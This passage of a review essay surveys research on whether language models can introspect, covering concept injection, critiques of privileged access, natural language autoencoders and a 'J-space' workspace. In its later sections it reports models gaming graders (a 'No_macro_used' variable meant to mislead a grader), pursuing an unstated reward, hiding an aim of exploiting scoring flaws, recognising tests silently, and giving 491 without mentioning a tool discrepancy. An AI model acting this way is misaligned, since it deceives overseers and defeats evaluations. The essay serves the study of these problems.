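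The model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely response, or by using what it had computed before the answer appeared, including its own prediction of the next word. To find out which, Lindsey injected the pattern for bread into the activations that came before the supplied answer, without changing the text, and checked how well the model could still copy out the original sentence. With the pattern injected, the model often accepted "bread" as intended. Injecting it later, while the model read the question about its intention, did not have this effect.

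So the model's answer depends partly on earlier activations that normally indicate what it was about to say. This is closer to Anscombe's practical knowledge than anything in the detection experiment, because the report is about an action and is not based only on observing it. But the model also made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind, much as people in choice-blindness experiments explain choices they never made.

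The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. In Opus 4.1, it peaked with injections slightly more than halfway through the model's layers, and injections at the layer that worked best for detecting thoughts did not produce it. Lindsey concludes that the model has several narrow mechanisms for reporting on itself, rather than one general ability to inspect its activations.

### What an outsider could work out

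Singh and colleagues argue that an experiment on introspection must meet two conditions. The first is privileged access, which means the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, which means the report must come from a representation about another representation, such as "my normal state has been altered". For example, someone who says "I believe it is raining" is reporting a belief rather than the weather, although the same observation could also lead them to say "it is raining".

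Several earlier results fail the first condition. In 2025, Ji-An and colleagues gave models sentences about everyday acts, such as telling a crying baby that you love or hate her. They labelled each sentence according to where the model's activations fell along a chosen direction. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences. The researchers took this as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

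But some of the labels closely followed whether the act was wrong, so a model could have learned to sort the sentences by their meaning. Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the ethical labels before they trained the probe that defined the direction. The new direction was still a property of the activations, so a model with access to them could in principle have learned it, but accuracy fell almost to what the model would have achieved by always choosing the more common label. For other directions, a simple classifier given only the words' initial representations, before any layer had processed them, did at least as well as the models.

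Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in a 2026 experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. The experimenters took a model that had learned that Paris is the capital of France and gave it text claiming that the capital is Rome. They measured how strongly each belief was present in the model's activations, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers that received only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and no sign of a conflict. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

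| Model | Belief measured | Model's prediction | Classifier with two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | Known fact | 46 | 50 |
| Llama 3-70B | Contradicting claim | 54 | 55 |
| Gemma 3-27B | Known fact | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma 3-27B | Contradicting claim | 42 | 50 |

The models may still have used their internal states, but these results can be explained without assuming that they did. Singh and colleagues accept that a better version of either test could meet the condition.

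In 2025, Song, Lederman, Hu and Mahowald proposed a stricter form of privileged access, which requires a system's report to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The classifiers need far less computation than a model with 70 billion parameters, so the earlier results fail this test as well. Concept injection does much better, because an outsider can't detect the injection from the prompt, which is the same either way. An outsider who could also read the activations might detect the injection with little computation, so the result depends on what we allow the outsider to see.

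### Injected thoughts and misleading prompts

Concept injection gives the model privileged access by design, but Singh and colleagues doubt that it shows second-order computation. In Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual when a concept had been injected and normal otherwise, so a correct answer could mean either that the model detected the injection or that it only detected something odd.

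To separate these possibilities, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. They used open models because the activations of Lindsey's Claude models are accessible only inside Anthropic. When the only possible answers were injection or nothing, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some detections and very few false alarms, and Llama detected more injections than Claude had. But both models often classified the misleading prompts as injections too.

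This mistake is understandable, since the prompt had put a concept into the model's activations and "nothing" was the only other answer. The next test was more informative because it let the models answer that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result when it had two answers to choose from, but it also failed when it had three. These results give no evidence that the open models detect changes to their activations as such. Claude might do better, and Singh and colleagues think training could probably teach a model to distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

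In a related objection from 2026, summarised by Singh and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that something is odd without being able to identify the injected concept, and that models often guess a common word. Lindsey's results contain signs of this. When Opus 4.1 noticed random patterns, it named apparently unrelated words, including "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania". A version of Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals gave false alarms, most often naming "apple" and "elephant".

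Opus 4.1 named the injected concept correctly in a fifth of trials, which guessing common words cannot explain. But the injection continued while the model wrote its answer, and injections make models write about the injected concept anyway. Lindsey accepts that the naming is unsurprising once the model has noticed something, and suggests that the model may notice it through a mechanism that detects unusual activations. The whole report could then result from this general mechanism and the injection's push towards a word such as "bread".

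Someone who defines introspection by what it does can reply that this is still a limited kind of introspection, because the model's report that something is unusual is true, was caused by the internal state, and could not be inferred from the prompt. Lindsey claims only "functional" awareness, which leaves open whether the model has any experience. Singh and colleagues grant that the researchers they criticise use functional definitions, but they object that phrases such as "introspective awareness" suggest something more.

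The functional reply covers Lindsey's first three criteria but not the requirement that the model represent the state as its own. Singh and colleagues give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The program could detect injections reliably without representing anything about its own processing. A real representation of the model's own abnormal processing should respond to many kinds of abnormality, including injections that leave the size of the activations unchanged, but not to large activations that have an ordinary cause. The model should also use the representation for other purposes, such as expressing less confidence. Singh and colleagues do not claim to have a decisive test, and a model that passed their test with three answers could still lack such a representation.

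### Translating activations into text

Researchers can also train another model to describe the activations, without using the original model's self-reports. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues did this for several Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor predicts the original activation from this description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make this prediction more accurate.

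The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction and $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 1.0 and the reconstruction gives 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. The systems they tested reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

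This measure doesn't require the verbaliser's descriptions to be in readable English, so the researchers first trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written when asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at a given point in a text. They then penalised the verbaliser for moving too far from this style. The two parts could still have developed a private code, but paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstructions, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

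The descriptions of the models' activations contained information that the models had left out of their output. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true. The descriptions mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it, but the model wrote neither of these things in its output.

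In a simpler test, the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in a description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single point in the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often. This is good evidence that the internal state affected the choice, though the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

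They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety and ability tests as tests. For each conversation, they described the activations at 50 random points and counted the model as aware if any description referred to a test. By this measure, it was aware in more than 5 per cent of conversations in 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 it never mentioned being tested. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer who was about to have it replaced, because it had learned that the engineer was having an affair. It declined without expressing suspicion, but a description of its activations referred to "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

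Counting a conversation as aware if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test makes false alarms more likely. If each description had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 5 per cent of conversations would count as aware. The researchers therefore ran the same procedure on 50 ordinary coding sessions and flagged two, both of which were about designing tests. The measure also rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It tended to fall when they made the tests more realistic.

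A model may suspect a test even when the descriptions don't show it. Across the blackmail test as a whole, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the descriptions showed this suspicion, partly because 50 points cover only a small part of a long answer. What the descriptions show also depends on the layer they come from. Another model had learned to exploit known flaws in the systems that score answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network referred to these flaws, which helped an automated auditor identify the hidden aim without seeing the training data. Descriptions from two thirds of the way through mentioned particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the aim behind them.

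### False descriptions and missing explanations

The verbaliser often invents details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it wrongly claimed that the text cited a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more accurate than specific ones, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several points in a text. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even though the reconstructions improved. These checks covered only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original, and not claims about what the model was thinking, which are much harder to check.

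Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction cannot settle whether such claims are true. They imagine a description with two parts: a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. The reconstructor could do as well without the second part, which describes what the state does, or with a false explanation in similar words.

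Claude's answer about the capital of the state where Dallas is illustrates the difference. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first indicates how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Either phrase would work equally well for a reconstructor that needed only to recover Texas.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means, and they go beyond reconstruction themselves with tests such as changing "reward" to "penalty". Šekrst and Geld accept that this test linked the state to the choice, but point out that the state could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs rather than a belief about reward. They make the same argument about awareness of being tested, because a state that represents only the artificial style of a prompt would also weaken when researchers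 make the prompt more realistic.

Their criticism is most serious for hidden aims and deliberate deception, where researchers usually have no independent record of what the model was doing. Even a perfectly accurate description would not be a self-report, because the model that acted did not produce it. It would show that the information was in the activations, but not that the model could state it.

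### States that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activations that it can report. They calculated how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect what the model writes, now or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

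Here $h_{\ell,t}$ denotes the activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ denotes the last layer's activations at the same token or a later one. Combining this matrix with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in its vocabulary. Because of the averaging, a direction stands for a word that the model is in a position to use, even if it is not about to write it. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the states they can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

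Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the direction for "soccer" was strongly active. When they replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model answered "rugby". To test whether the J-space was special, they split the model's representations of concepts into parts inside and outside the J-space, then swapped one part at a time. The inside part accounted for only about 6 to 7 per cent of the variation.

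A similar experiment used questions with an unstated step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each replacement worked. When the task was naming an item, a replacement worked if the new item became one of the model's five most probable answers. For questions with an unstated step, the new answer had to become the most probable one.

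| Part exchanged | Naming an item | Question with an unstated step |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the J-space | 59 | 61 |
| Outside the J-space | 5 | 28 |
| Outside, with the J-space held fixed | 0 | 6 |

The naming result follows partly from the method, because the researchers chose the directions for their effect on the model's words. The result for unstated steps is more surprising, because the model never writes "spider". It suggests that a model also reasons with many of the states it can report.

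Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-space to repeat part of Lindsey's experiment. They added the direction for a word such as "lightning" only while the model read the question, and began its answer for it with a statement that it had detected a thought. In most trials, the model then named the right concept. It did not write "lightning" earlier in the answer, so the injection was not simply making it write the word at every opportunity. This is better evidence than Lindsey's that a model can identify an injected concept, but it is not evidence that a model can detect one, because the researchers wrote the claim of detection themselves.

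The J-space is inspired by global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many separate processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, describe several close similarities between the J-space and the brain's workspace in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues also note differences. For instance, information in the brain's workspace circulates through feedback loops, whereas a language model passes it forward from layer to layer. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

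*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, finds the evidence for some kind of working memory strong but considers the J-space only a rough approximation of it. The method has a direction for each token, so it can miss concepts that have no single-token name, and it sometimes indicates concepts that aren't there. The review also notes that the method finds the variables a model stores but reveals little about how the model computes them.

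### A content and its effect on an action

A model can report information correctly even if the representation it reports from did not cause its action. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and asked it to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all three tasks. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" there, the model named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

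If asked why it had continued in Spanish, this model might answer that it had recognised the passage as Spanish. That answer would correctly report information the model had. But changing the state that let it report the language did not change its writing, so that state was not what kept it writing in Spanish. The experiment used only eight passages, but the difference between the tasks was very clear.

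In another task, a model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, so it had to track their length to know where to break them. No numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping the directions that represent numbers did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65. The model used the line length in both tasks, but put it into a reportable form only when the question required it.

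An explanation also has to cover how different pieces of information combined to produce the action. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a case in which Opus 4.6 had to compute a sum with a software tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model gave 491 as the result and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this. Both numbers influenced the answer, but the model's own result did so more strongly. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the point where the model wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. If the model had reported only that it had both numbers in mind, the report would have been accurate but would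 not have explained why it chose 491.
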